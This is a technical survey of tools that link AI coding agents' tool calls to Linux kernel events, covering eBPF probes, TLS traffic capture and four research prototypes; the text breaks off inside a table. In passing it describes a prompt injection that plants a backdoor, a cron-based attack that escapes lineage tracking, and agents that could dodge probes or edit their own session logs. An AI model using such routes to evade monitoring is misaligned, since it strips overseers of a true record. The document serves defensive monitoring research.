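# Linking an AI agent's tool calls to operating-system events

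## Two records of one agent run

An AI agent is a language model joined to *agent software*, which lets the model's output act on a computer. The model produces only text, so to run a program or change a file it returns a *tool call*, a structured request that names an action and gives its arguments. The agent software then carries out the request. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor Agent and Gemini CLI work this way. The resulting process starts, file opens and network connections are ordinary operating-system events, and nothing in them shows that a model prompted them.

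An agent run can therefore leave two records. One holds the *model traffic*, meaning the prompts, responses and tool calls that pass between the agent software and the model. The other holds *kernel events*, which are records of what the kernel (the core of the operating system) did. An investigator who wants to know why a file vanished, or which of five agents sent data to an unknown address, needs both records and needs to know which entries in one correspond to entries in the other. An *attribution* is a claim that a particular kernel event resulted from a particular tool call, model interaction or agent. Since 2025, several research groups have built prototypes that produce attributions automatically, mostly on Linux.

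### From a request to a running process

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and state. The framework and the loop make up the agent software, which sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software executes it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a response without a tool call. The model often runs on a provider's server, in which case the model traffic crosses the network encrypted.

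In this constructed example, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing login test, and the model returns a tool call for the shell with the argument `pytest tests/test_auth.py`. (pytest runs tests written in Python.) The agent software is already running as process 4100. Starting another program on Linux takes two *system calls*, which are a program's requests to the kernel. The first, from the fork family, creates a near copy of process 4100 under a new number, 4120. Process 4120 then calls `execve`, which replaces the copied program with a shell, the program that interprets command lines.

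The shell splits the command into words, finds pytest and repeats the same two steps. `fork` produces process 4121, and `execve` loads Python into it because pytest is a Python script. Python opens and reads `tests/test_auth.py`. The login test needs user accounts, so process 4121 also connects to a database on the same machine. Pytest then writes a list of the failed tests to the `.pytest_cache` folder, prints its report and exits. Process 4100 collects the printed text and puts it into the next prompt as the result of the tool call. Processes 4120 and 4121 descend from 4100, and the tree of such descendants is the agent's *process lineage*.

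### Watching the kernel with eBPF

Three of the four prototypes compared below collect their kernel events with *eBPF*, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The name originally stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", after an older tool for filtering network traffic, but according to the *eBPF Documentation* it no longer stands for anything. eBPF is useful because it lets a monitor add code to a running kernel without changing the kernel's source or loading a kernel module, which could crash the machine.

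This is tolerable because a component called the verifier checks each eBPF program before the kernel accepts it. The verifier works through the program's possible paths and rejects it if it might run forever, read memory out of bounds or use a variable that has no value yet. It checks only that the program is safe to run, and according to the documentation it should not be treated as a security tool that inspects what the program does. A compiler then translates the program into machine code. eBPF programs have to work within tight limits. In *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the programs that had to recognise prompts and responses each had 512 bytes of stack (working memory for a function's local data). To remember anything from one event to the next, an eBPF program stores it in a *map*, a table that ordinary programs can also read. Loading an eBPF program normally takes administrator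 rights or a specific privilege.

Each eBPF program needs an attachment point, or *probe*, and three kinds matter here. A *tracepoint* is a fixed place that kernel developers have provided for observation. The tracepoint `sched_process_exec`, for instance, fires whenever a process loads a new program, so it would fire when 4120 became a shell and when 4121 became Python. A *kprobe* attaches to a function, or almost any instruction, inside the kernel. It can reach places that have no tracepoint, such as the internals of opening a file, but those internals may change with the next kernel release. Kprobes have existed since 2005. According to O'Reilly's *What Is eBPF, and Why Is It Important?*, eBPF programs have been able to attach to them since 2015, which it treats as the start of a revolution in Linux tracing. A *uprobe* attaches to code in ordinary programs and libraries. Placed on the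 encryption library that process 4100 uses, a uprobe can copy a prompt just before encryption and a response just after decryption, so the same facility can collect both records.

### The two traces side by side

This table shows the constructed run as it would appear in an application trace and a kernel trace. The kernel column includes only selected events because Python opens many library files before it runs the test.

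| Stage | Application trace | Kernel trace |
|---|---|---|
| Request | User message: "repair the login test" | 4100 sends encrypted data to the model provider |
| Tool call | Call 1, shell: `pytest tests/test_auth.py` | 4100 receives encrypted data |
| Start | Execution of call 1 begins | 4100 forks 4120, which loads `sh`; 4120 forks 4121, which loads `python3` with the arguments `pytest tests/test_auth.py` |
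| Work | No entry | 4121 opens `tests/test_auth.py`, connects to 127.0.0.1 on port 5432 and writes to `.pytest_cache` |
| Result | Call 1 returns "1 failed, 4 passed" | 4121 exits with status 1, then 4120 does the same |

The left column has no process numbers, no database connection and no cache file. It also gives no independent evidence that pytest ran, because the entry "1 failed, 4 passed" is just the text the agent software reported. The right column shows all the activity but not the reasons for it. It has no reference to a login test that needs repair, and if the agent had made thirty tool calls, thirty shells would appear under process 4100 with nothing to show which call each belonged to.

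Two older families of tools each produce one of these columns. Langfuse and LangSmith are products for *application tracing*, in which the developer, or the framework the developer builds on, inserts code that reports each step as a *span*. A span is a timed record with attributes, and nested spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open project for telemetry standards, tries to give these records a common vocabulary in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. In one example from the conventions, a model returns a tool call with an identifier, the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris", and the tool's reply carries the same identifier and the result "rainy, 57°F". A call can therefore be joined to its reported result by comparing the two identifiers. Tool calls are hard to match to operating-system events because Linux does not copy such an identifier into the processes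 that a call starts.

Even the left column may contain less in practice than the table shows. The conventions make message text opt-in because it is likely to contain private data, so a conforming trace can consist of model names, token counts and timings. The conventions are also unfinished, with a status of "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the blog of the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there as of August 21.

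*System monitoring* produces the right-hand column. Falco and Tracee, two security tools, trace system calls across a machine, regardless of which program makes them. They would detect the database connection but, as Zheng and colleagues point out, could not distinguish an agent that writes a data-analysis script from a compromised agent that writes a malicious one.

Sources disagree somewhat about how deep the fault in application tracing goes. Zheng and colleagues call application tracing "fundamentally blind" to what happens outside the instrumented program. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) more carefully argues that an application trace cannot provide independent evidence, even though a developer can put almost any fact in a span, including a process number or a file name. If the agent software reports that a command ran, the report is evidence about the agent software, and someone still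 has to check the machine. This seems the better diagnosis because it also covers a trace that is complete but wrong.

In an experiment in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent launched a script that wrote a temporary file. Another process then renamed the file, and a separate script on the same machine later read it. Langfuse recorded the agent's model calls and instrumented steps, but not the processes or file operations. The kernel monitor recorded the processes and file operations, including the later read, but no prompts. Cui and colleagues do not present this as a defect specific to Langfuse, which can join separate components if each passes on a shared trace identifier. Here, the plain file did not pass on an identifier, and the second script was not instrumented.

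Both halves of the problem have been studied before. Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) made an early call for agent observability in *AgentOps*. They surveyed 17 tools, found that most tooling concentrated on prompts and model metrics, and drew up a taxonomy of what to trace, such as goals, plans and tools, all at the application level. The idea of drawing processes and files as one connected graph comes from research on *whole-system provenance*, which records how each object on a machine derives from others, in systems such as PASS, Hi-Fi and CamFlow. A provenance graph of the example would run from the cache file back to process 4121 and then to process 4100. It would stop there, with the agent's entire session as a single node, as Bao and colleagues observe of such graphs.

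### Four links in the semantic gap

The distance between the two records is usually called the *semantic gap*. Zheng and colleagues use the term for the gap between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level actions. Wong and Chen mean a narrower gap, between what an integration point reported and what the machine recorded. A system could close the narrower gap completely without closing the wider one. The wider gap is easier to reason about as four links, any of which can fail while the others hold.

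**From input to tool call.** In the example, the model received a request to repair a test and returned a command that runs the test, and few people would doubt that the two are connected. But a coding agent's prompt also contains source files, earlier tool results and web pages. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to refactor code, reads a page with a hidden instruction while looking up documentation, and inserts a backdoor. A record of the model traffic can show that the hidden text entered the prompt before the model returned the tool call, but that order doesn't establish that the text caused the call. Testing this would require running the model again several times without the page and comparing the results.

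**From tool call to process.** If nothing else was running, process 4121 came from call 1. But if two sub-agents inside process 4100 run the same test in the same second, two shells appear with the same parent, the same arguments and almost the same start time. A recorder that picks one of them may link the call to the wrong shell, creating a *false link*. Picking neither leaves a *missed link*, a real connection that goes unrecorded. Wong and Chen consider the false link the greater danger in any record meant for accountability, because it can "blame Agent A for an effect caused by Agent B". Their system therefore uses *abstention*, which means drawing no link when the evidence does not single out one candidate.

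**From process to lasting effect.** Process 4121 exits within seconds, but the list of failed tests in `.pytest_cache` stays on disk, where a later test run may read it, perhaps next week and under a different parent process. This case is harmless, but Bao and colleagues build an attack with the same structure. An agent writes a script and an entry in the crontab, the schedule that the system service cron uses to start programs. An hour later, cron starts a shell that opens a connection to the attacker. Because cron does not descend from the agent, the agent's process lineage does not include the shell or its connection. Process and file events cannot capture some lasting effects at all. The `connect` event in the example gives the database's address but not the queries, so it cannot show whether the test deleted a user account.

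**From effect to purpose.** Suppose the login test did delete an account. It might have done so legitimately, to clean up after itself, or because a planted instruction led the model to write the deletion into the test. The processes, files and connection are the same in both cases, so even a perfect set of links between tool calls and kernel events would not tell them apart. Judging the deletion requires knowing what the user asked for and what counts as a reasonable way of doing it. Cui and colleagues leave purpose out of their system on principle. Wong and Chen grade the evidence for a link separately from the severity of the behaviour, because the severity of an act doesn't determine how strong the evidence for its link is.

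### Four prototypes

The four systems work on different links, and their results are stated with very different degrees of confidence. AgentSight, the first of the four, combines several signals to match model responses with system actions. It then passes the trace to an *observer model*, a second language model used to judge whether the activity looks suspicious or faulty. Agent-Warden works only on the third link. It uses *provenance labels*, which the monitor keeps for a process or file to record its connection to earlier agent activity. AgentLoupe ties such labels to the model traffic, so that a label can be traced to a particular prompt, and also passes its traces to an observer model. ExecWeave gets its agent-side data from adapters for particular products and frameworks. On the operating-system side, it takes periodic snapshots of running processes and connections or, on Linux, can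 use strace, a tool that reports the system calls of the processes it follows. It does not use eBPF.

Zheng and colleagues write that their signals "definitively establish causal relationships", and Bao and colleagues also call their associations definitive. When Wong and Chen's matcher infers a link, they mark it as non-causal. This difference in wording does not reflect a difference in measured accuracy, because none of the four papers reports how often its links are right across a varied set of real agent runs. Bao and colleagues say they have not measured their rates of false and missed links.

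| Prototype | Date | What it records | How it links | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | August 2025 | Decrypted model traffic; processes, file access and connections, through eBPF | Process lineage, closeness in time and matching arguments | Causal links from model responses to system actions; three case studies of attacks and faults |
| Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues | September 2026 | Processes and the reading, writing and renaming of regular files, through eBPF; no model traffic | Provenance labels that spread by four fixed rules | A cautious association with the monitored agent, not with a prompt; the expected chain in all 30 runs of one scenario on each tested setup |
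| AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues | October 2026 | Decrypted model traffic; processes, files and sockets, through eBPF | Provenance labels that start at a prompt and pass through processes, files and sockets | Links to the originating model interaction even after long delays; two case studies |
| ExecWeave, by Wong and Chen | October 2026 | Reports from agent products and frameworks; processes, files and connections, through snapshots or strace | A link only if exactly one observed process fits the command | An inferred association, with no claim of causation |

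## Capturing what the agent and the model say to each other

An agent normally reaches a hosted model over HTTPS, so a monitor that copies packets off the network gets only ciphertext. The agent software encrypts the traffic with the TLS protocol, using a library that runs inside its own process. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both attach their uprobes to that library.

### Reading the text on either side of encryption

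OpenSSL is a widely used TLS library, and BoringSSL is Google's variant of it. In both, a program sends data by calling `SSL_write` with the address and length of the text to encrypt. It receives data by calling `SSL_read` with the address of an empty buffer, which the library fills with decrypted text. A uprobe on `SSL_write` can copy the text as soon as the function starts. When `SSL_read` starts, the buffer is still empty, so the monitor saves its address and copies the contents when the function returns.

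In the running example, process 4100 calls `SSL_write` with an HTTP request. The request body is in JSON, a text format for structured data, and contains the model's name, the system prompt, the available tools and the conversation so far, including the message about the login test. The uprobe copies this text before the library encrypts it and the kernel sends it. The agent's developers don't have to change anything, and the traffic doesn't have to pass through a proxy.

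The copy is the same text the provider gets after decryption, so it is good evidence of what the agent software sent, but it doesn't show that the tool results in it are true.

*Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), a post by eunomia, the open-source group behind AgentSight, describes one such capture. The developers recorded Claude Code at work for about 30 seconds and got 3,088 events (45 writes and 3,043 reads). These contained 12 requests to the model and 2,072 streaming events from its replies, along with telemetry and log uploads unrelated to tool calls.

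### Rebuilding a streamed tool call

The reads outnumber the writes because the provider streams its replies. While the model is still producing output, the provider keeps one HTTP response open and sends *server-sent events*, which are small text messages with a name and some data. In Anthropic's format, one event opens the message, others open a block of text or a tool call and add to it piece by piece, and a last one closes the message. The tool call in the example might arrive as an event that names the shell tool, followed by the fragments `{"command": "pyt`, `est tests/test_` and `auth.py"}`. No single fragment is a usable command, so a monitor has to join them before comparing the call with a process's arguments.

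AgentLoupe's decoder, which runs in user space, removes the length markers that HTTP puts between chunks of a response, decompresses the body (gzip, deflate or Brotli) and joins the events into a complete response. It has to keep state between reads because one `SSL_read` can end partway through an event or a compressed block. Request headers that eunomia captured from Claude Code show that it also accepts zstd compression, which Bao and colleagues do not list. Their decoder would presumably receive a zstd response intact but be unable to decompress it.

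The decoder also has to separate traffic by TLS connection. In eunomia's tests, one Claude Code process had four open connections to Anthropic and made all its TLS calls from a single thread. Fragments of two replies could therefore alternate in the capture under the same process and thread IDs, and only the connection would distinguish them. AgentLoupe ties its identifiers to both the connection and the thread.

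Then the decoder has to recognise the end of a reply. OpenAI-style streams often finish with a closing marker, but some servers stop after a chunk that gives the reason for finishing. *agent trace*, the test documentation of another agent tracer called AcTrail, includes this case. A decoder that relied on the closing marker could still treat the tool call as unfinished after the agent software had run it. The parser also has to match the HTTP version. Claude Code used HTTP/1.1, which is readable as text once decrypted, but HTTP/2 uses binary frames, so an agent that used it would require another parser.

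### Recognising prompts inside the kernel

AgentSight can interpret captured text in its user-space program. AgentLoupe has to recognise a prompt sooner, because it gives the sending thread an identifier that later kernel events will carry. It therefore classifies messages in eBPF, where reading a prompt is difficult because a coding agent's request can run to hundreds of kilobytes and the eBPF stack holds only 512 bytes.

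Bao and colleagues put the text in a *per-CPU map*, which has a separate copy for each processor core, so that cores handling traffic at the same time don't overwrite each other's data. They search it with `bpf_loop`, a kernel function available since Linux 5.17 that satisfies the verifier by limiting how many times a step can repeat.

Requests pass through `SSL_write` and responses through `SSL_read`, so the direction of the call already separates them. The search then uses only keywords to identify prompts and model responses. The program does not need the whole message for this, because the identifying fields in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats come near the start. AgentLoupe caps each captured record at roughly 128 KiB and marks incomplete records with the flags `truncated` and `bytes_lost`, so that the decoder does not treat a partial message as complete.

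Truncation is likely to affect long sessions most, because each request repeats the whole conversation, with the newest message last. If the software hands over the request in one call and the monitor keeps only the beginning, the missing part may be the web page or tool result that led to the next command. AgentSight has a larger limit, a 512 KB buffer, but eunomia warns that it may still cut off large requests.

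Tool calls are safer because replies arrive in small pieces. If the monitor misses a tool call, the call should also appear in the next request as part of the conversation, although that copy comes from the agent software, not the provider.

Keyword matching also limits AgentLoupe to the message formats it recognises. Bao and colleagues report no error rate for this step, so it is unclear how often the program would misclassify a message, for example by treating a telemetry upload that quotes a prompt as a new prompt.

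### Finding the encryption functions in each agent

This works only if the uprobes are in the right place. That place is easy to find when a program uses the operating system's copy of OpenSSL, because the library file has a table of *symbols* that gives each function's name and address. But eunomia's experience with Claude Code suggests that attaching to the correct TLS entry point can take a good deal of work, although Bao and colleagues describe it as all that is needed to adapt AgentLoupe to another agent.

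AgentSight's TLS monitor, sslsniff, worked on older versions of Claude Code, which ran on the JavaScript runtime Node.js, but it recorded nothing on version 2.1.39. That version was a single 213 MB file built with a different runtime, Bun, with the TLS library BoringSSL compiled into it and the names of the TLS functions removed. The monitor therefore had no separate library to attach to and couldn't find the functions by name.

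Bun is open source, and its developers publish a build of each release that still has the function names. The eunomia developers, using Claude Code to help with the analysis, found Bun's version number in the Claude Code file and downloaded the matching build. They copied the first bytes of `SSL_read`, `SSL_write` and `SSL_do_handshake` (which sets up a connection) from that build and searched the Claude Code file for the same bytes.

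The byte patterns for `SSL_read` and `SSL_do_handshake` each matched once in Claude Code. The pattern for `SSL_write` matched in 13 places because many functions begin the same way, so the developers chose among the matches by their distance from `SSL_read`. In the Bun build, `SSL_write` starts 3,232 bytes after `SSL_read`, and one of the 13 matches in Claude Code lay at exactly that distance. sslsniff now tries function names first and falls back on these byte patterns. A different compiler or version of BoringSSL could change the bytes, and someone would then have to find new patterns.

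With the probes in place, the developers ran a 60-second capture that contained telemetry but no conversation requests. They suspected that Bun encrypted model traffic by a separate route, but after tracing several other functions, they found that nobody had sent the model a message during the capture. Another attempt had recorded nothing because it filtered for a thread named "claude", while Bun makes its network calls from a thread named "HTTP Client". Neither capture produced an error message, so an investigator who finds no model traffic should send a known prompt and check that it appears before concluding that the agent was idle.

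This weakens one of the arguments behind AgentSight. Zheng and colleagues chose to observe agents from outside because kernel and network interfaces are stable while agent frameworks change quickly. That is fair for system calls, but the uprobe attaches to a function inside the agent's own program. Within about six months of the paper, sslsniff could no longer attach to that function in Claude Code.

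Go programs need different probes because Go has its own TLS code. AcTrail attaches to the `Read` and `Write` methods of Go's `crypto/tls` package. If an agent connects to its model over unencrypted HTTP, AcTrail can read the text at the socket instead.

### Supported agents, and another AgentSight

Zheng and colleagues have since automated much of this search. According to the documentation for AgentSight 1.0.29, its `record` command finds the program file and TLS library by itself for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Kimi Code, Grok Build and Python agents such as aider. It can also monitor agents in Docker containers, such as OpenClaw. The list ends with "any command", but there are limits. The code editor Cursor, for example, mostly runs on macOS or Windows, and its TLS code is in a program file without symbols and in a helper process. Its messages are also in a binary format, protobuf, so even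 if AgentSight captures them, it cannot interpret them as model events.

For Cursor, AgentSight reads the session files that the editor saves to disk. AgentSight's live view, `top`, can also read session files for other agents on Windows and macOS, or on Linux when the user lacks administrator rights. Anyone who relies on AgentSight's output needs to know whether it came from these files, because the agent software writes them.

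Alibaba has a separate project also called AgentSight. It is part of ANOLISA, a collection of Linux components for agents, and its code is in `src/agentsight/`, according to a third-party blog post, hackgptdeveloper's *anolisa alibaba agentic os* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's *Using AgentSight* (2026) describes an eBPF tool that counts tokens, audits model calls and commands, and displays sessions in a dashboard. In that document, the tool covers OpenClaw and Copilot Shell, another part of ANOLISA. Another edition of the documentation, Alibaba Cloud's *How to use AgentSight*, also includes Claude Code, but builds made with Bun must be version 2.1.113 or later. The two projects are easy to confuse because both use Rust and eBPF and their web interfaces use neighbouring ports, 7395 and 7396. The case studies by Zheng and colleagues and the comparisons in the AgentLoupe paper concern the academic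 project.

### Hooks, session files and general instrumentation

The agent software provides much of the same information with far less effort. ExecWeave, by Wong and Chen, has integrations for Claude Code, Codex, Google Antigravity, Cursor and OpenCode, and adapters for the agent frameworks CAMEL, AutoGen and MetaGPT.

Some of these products offer *hooks*. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes them for Cursor and Claude Code. At set points, such as just before it sends a prompt, the agent software starts a separate program and passes it the current data as JSON. That program can record the data, change it or block the step.

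With hooks and adapters, a monitor can receive a whole tool call without decrypting or reassembling anything, sometimes with the identity of the session and sub-agent. But the agent software produces the record, so an action is missing if the product has no hook for it. If one hook logs a prompt before another removes a password from it, the log also differs from what the model received.

Wong and Chen point out that finding a file's contents in a hook's data also does not prove that any process read the file. They tested the adapters on one real run with AutoGen and a small local model. The run completed four requests and four responses without a model failure.

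The ADR system, which Li and colleagues built at Uber, relies mainly on session files. Its sensor reads the databases and log files that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep on disk, and combines the entries into sessions that contain prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results. It also records the user's Python and JavaScript packages and the configuration of external tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Captured model traffic doesn't necessarily include the packages or the configuration.

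The sensor runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average. ADR had reached more than 7,200 machines, far wider use than the papers on the four prototypes report. Those machines were MacBooks, where a monitor built on Linux eBPF would not have run.

Li and colleagues also considered a gateway, a server that sits between the agent and the model and copies their messages. They rejected it because it requires changes to the agent software, misses the local context and, by their account, does not work with streamed responses.

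The agent software writes session files for its own use and can leave things out. An agent with a shell normally runs under the user's account, so it could probably also edit its own history in the hour before the sensor reads it. Li and colleagues do not discuss this, but they report that, because of the delay, passwords and keys had often left the company by the time ADR found them in a session. They added a hook that checks prompts before the agent software sends them.

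OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI) is a more general tool that traces web requests, database queries and other service traffic. According to the documentation for version 0.7.0, the only language model providers it covered were OpenAI and Anthropic. A fuller edition adds Gemini, Amazon's Bedrock, Qwen, Ollama and MCP, among others. According to OpenTelemetry's configuration guide, OBI extracts the contents of a provider's messages only if the operator sets the flag for that provider.

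As with AgentSight's probes, the monitor makes the record, so the agent software cannot reword what it sent. Its messages can still go unrecorded if it uses a provider or message format that OBI does not support. A script that the agent writes and runs could also avoid a uprobe by calling a model through a TLS library that the monitor isn't watching.

### What stays with the provider

None of these records cover what happens on the provider's servers. The model turned the prompt into `pytest tests/test_auth.py` there, and neither a probe nor a hook on the developer's machine can observe that computation. Wong and Chen note the same limit in their own storage, where a "complete" record preserves everything the source supplied, which does not include the model's hidden state.

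Some responses include reasoning text, which ADR stores to show how the agent interpreted the prompt and planned its actions. That text is useful to an investigator, but it is also model output, and a trace cannot establish that it matches the computation that produced the tool call. If the model runs locally, the investigator can also watch its process, but the process's file accesses and connections don't explain why the model produced one command and not another.

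Providers can also run tools on their own machines. If a provider runs a web search, for example, the local record has at most the request and the result, so the investigator needs the provider's telemetry to learn which processes performed it. The same is true of remote tool servers run by third parties.

### Prompts, source code and secrets in the trace

A capture of model traffic is at least as sensitive as the agent's work. A coding agent's requests can contain source code, rows from a database and any password the agent has read from a configuration file. They also contain the user's login. eunomia's capture includes the authorization header, with the token that Claude Code uses to identify itself to Anthropic. Anyone who obtained the trace could try to use that token while it remained valid.

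A probe may also collect more than the operator intended. A uprobe attaches to a program file, so it fires for every process that runs the file unless the operator restricts it. In eunomia's capture, 103 of the 3,088 events came from a second Claude Code process. On a shared machine, the second process could be a colleague's session.

Storage creates further risks. AgentSight's `record` command saves its database in the current directory by default, and the documentation warns users to treat it as sensitive. A coding agent's current directory is often a repository, so a careless commit could publish the whole trace. Alibaba Cloud's AgentSight starts its dashboard automatically on all network interfaces, and the documentation explains how to open it through the server's public address. The dashboard shows user input and model prompts, so they are exposed if the firewall lets everyone reach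 that port. If AgentSight or AgentLoupe uses an observer model hosted by a provider, the captured text leaves the machine again.

Uber's ADR system keeps session text for 13 months and gives only security staff access to it. The system scans stored sessions for secrets, removes those secrets where possible, and encrypts the data in transit. Li and colleagues report that legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

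ExecWeave's framework adapters store only metadata by default. This exposes less data, but it can leave out details an investigator needs to link a call to a process. In the example, a record without content might show that the model requested a shell command at a certain time, but not that the command was `pytest tests/test_auth.py`.

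## Recording processes, files and connections, and what it costs

A captured tool call shows only what the agent software received, so the monitor must separately record what then happened on the machine. AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe use eBPF probes in the kernel for this. ExecWeave's portable collector takes periodic snapshots instead, which also works on macOS and Windows.

### Probes for processes, files and connections

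Agent-Warden follows each process using `sched_process_exec`, which fires when a program is loaded, and two other tracepoints. In the running example, `sched_process_fork` fires when process 4100 creates 4120, so the monitor can record 4100 as the parent. `sched_process_exit` fires when 4120 ends. Linux creates processes and the threads inside them with the same family of calls, so Agent-Warden keeps one record for all the threads in a process to avoid treating each one as a separate process.

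Exit events matter because Linux reuses process numbers. If a monitor still listed 4121 after pytest had exited, an unrelated program that later received that number would look like part of the agent's run. Cui and colleagues built two versions of Agent-Warden that remove old records differently. Warden-Hash keeps its records in an eBPF map indexed by process number and has to delete old entries itself. Warden-Local attaches each record to the kernel's own data structure for the process, so the kernel frees both together. According to Wong and Chen's documentation, ExecWeave uses creation times to distinguish processes with the same number.

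File access takes more work to record. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a *file descriptor*, a small number that the program uses in later calls. A `write` event might therefore contain descriptor 3 but not the file's name, so the monitor has to keep track of which file each descriptor refers to. AgentSight does this in its user-space program. AgentLoupe also has probes on the `dup` and `fcntl` calls, which can give an open file a second descriptor.

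Programs can also open a file in more than one way. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) had to instrument `creat`, `open`, `openat` and `openat2` to record file creation at the system-call level. A monitor that covered only one of these calls would miss files that programs opened through the others.

The table lists the probes that the three eBPF papers name for each kind of activity, including network connections.

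| Activity | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process creation | Fork events | Tracepoint `sched_process_fork` | Kprobes on `clone` and `fork` |
| Program start | Tracepoint `sched_process_exec`, kprobe on `execve` | Tracepoint `sched_process_exec` | Kprobe on `execve` |
| Exit | Not named | Tracepoint `sched_process_exit` | Not named |
| Files | Kprobe on `openat2` | Probes on the return from read, write and rename | Kprobes on open and write |
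| Network | Kprobe on `connect` | None | Kprobes on `connect`, `accept`, send and receive |

The kprobes that Zheng and colleagues list are examples, and the released program records more than their paper mentions. The documentation for AgentSight 0.2.20 lists exit status, duration, and the files that a process created, wrote, renamed or deleted.

### Following the agent's descendants

A developer's machine may also run a browser, an editor and a backup program, all of which open files constantly. AgentSight discards their events inside the kernel by following process lineage. Such a filter can keep the agent's process IDs in an eBPF map. In the example, the map would start with 4100. When 4100 forks 4120, the eBPF program finds the parent in the map and adds the child, and it does the same for 4121. When a file or network event occurs, the program sends a record to user space only if the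 current process is in the map.

Zheng and colleagues prefer this to a fixed list of commands because an agent that cannot use one program may do the same thing with another. For example, a rule that recorded only `git` would miss an agent that downloaded the same files with `curl`.

Filtering early also saves CPU time. Houssel and colleagues ran the same workload in two containers, traced only one, and compared three ways to exclude the other's events. When each container started the small program `echo` 50,000 times, filtering in user space added 1.66% to CPU time, and filtering inside the eBPF program, as AgentSight does, added 0.85%. The third method added 0.45%. It attached the eBPF program to the traced container's *cgroup*, a kernel grouping of processes, so that the program did not run for processes elsewhere. This method would suit an agent that runs in its own container.

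A lineage filter can discard real consequences of the agent's actions. In the example, the database server was already running and does not descend from process 4100. If the login test deletes a user account, the server writes the change to disk, and the filter drops that write. The trace would contain pytest's connection to the server but nothing the server did as a result.

Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe cannot restrict file events in this way, because they are meant to detect when an unrelated process uses a file that the agent wrote. They also have to check file accesses by other processes and look up whether each file has a provenance label. This adds work to each event, including events from programs unrelated to the agent.

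### Checking whether an operation succeeded

A probe at the start of a system call records a request, which the kernel may refuse. A program looking for a library, for example, may try several folders before it finds the right one, and each wrong guess is an `open` call that fails. If the monitor treated every call as a file access, its trace would include files that do not exist.

Agent-Warden therefore waits for the kernel function to return, using either a kretprobe (a kprobe for returns) or a newer equivalent called fexit. `read` and `write` return the number of bytes transferred, and Agent-Warden updates its records only if that number is greater than zero. For `rename`, it requires a return value of zero, which means success. Without these checks, a process that had been denied access to one of the agent's files could appear to have received data from it.

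Houssel and colleagues point out that refused attempts reveal what an intruder tried to do, but that a provenance graph should contain only what happened. A monitor could serve both purposes by storing refused attempts as events without drawing links from them.

Checking the result uses more CPU time, because most kinds of probe need one attachment to read the arguments and another to read the result. In a test that created 50,000 files, Houssel and colleagues attached programs to the kernel's security checks with fentry, the counterpart of fexit for the start of a function. Adding the second attachment raised CPU overhead from 7.01% to 10.01%.

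They favour *LSM hooks*, the points where the kernel calls its security modules to decide whether to allow an operation. An eBPF program that is last in line at such a hook runs only if every other module has allowed the operation, so a single attachment gives both the arguments and the decision. In the file test, this added 7.27%. An allowed operation can still fail, for example when a write fills the disk, and the hook runs too early to give the number of bytes transferred. Agent-Warden's rules would still need the return value.

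The return value of `connect` doesn't always show whether a network connection succeeded. If a program asks for a connection without waiting for it, `connect` returns a code meaning "in progress" before the other machine has answered. ExecWeave's strace backend distinguishes failed and pending attempts from successful calls. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues describe how their kprobes treat failed calls, so it is safer to treat a `connect` event in their traces as an attempt.

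### Opening a file and reading its contents

A successful open does not show that a program read anything. A program may open a file to lock it, to add a line at the end, or to check whether the file can be opened. Reading takes a further call, and the program may stop after the first few bytes.

The prototypes differ in what they count as accessing a file. AgentLoupe passes a file's label to a process when the process opens the file, even if the process immediately closes it. Agent-Warden waits until a read returns data. ExecWeave's strace backend records successful opens and whether the program asked for read or write access, but Wong and Chen state that these records do not describe the bytes read or written afterwards.

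Agent-Warden's rule gives better evidence that data reached the process. AgentLoupe's rule will probably create more false links, but its probe on opening files runs less often, because a program may open a file once and read from it thousands of times. It can also catch a program that opens a file and gets the contents without calling `read`, for example by memory-mapping it.

None of the four prototypes follows individual bytes through a program. If pytest, running as process 4121, reads the first line of a configuration file that also contains a password, Agent-Warden records a successful read of that file. The record doesn't show whether pytest read the password or used any of what it read.

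### Polling for short-lived processes

ExecWeave's portable collector polls the operating system for a list of processes and connections at set intervals. This needs no eBPF privileges, but the collector misses any process that starts and exits between snapshots. AgentSight's live view, `top`, also uses process snapshots when it lacks the privileges for eBPF, according to the documentation for AgentSight 1.0.29.

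Wong and Chen measured how much their collector missed. A test program started a child process that slept for a set time, and opened a connection to a local server. The program recorded the child's process number and the connection, and the researchers compared this record with the collector's output. They tried eight sleep times from 5 to 1,000 milliseconds and six polling intervals from 20 milliseconds, the shortest the software allows, to 500 milliseconds. They ran each of the 48 combinations 30 times, varying the start time so that the child did not always begin at the same point between snapshots.

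Starting and stopping a process takes time, so a child process set to sleep for 5 milliseconds existed for about 16, as measured by its parent. The collector found it in 18 of 30 runs at the 20-millisecond interval and in none at 500 milliseconds. Results for connections were nearly the same, with 19 detections at the shorter interval and none at the longer one.

These numbers roughly fit a simple calculation. If snapshots are instantaneous and occur every *T* milliseconds, a process that starts at a random moment and runs for *d* milliseconds has a *d*/*T* chance of appearing in a snapshot, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this to the six combinations that Wong and Chen report in detail.

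| Requested sleep | Median observed lifetime | Polling interval | Detections expected in 30 runs | Actual detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 16.4 ms | 20 ms | 25 | 18 |
| 5 ms | 16.2 ms | 500 ms | 1 | 0 |
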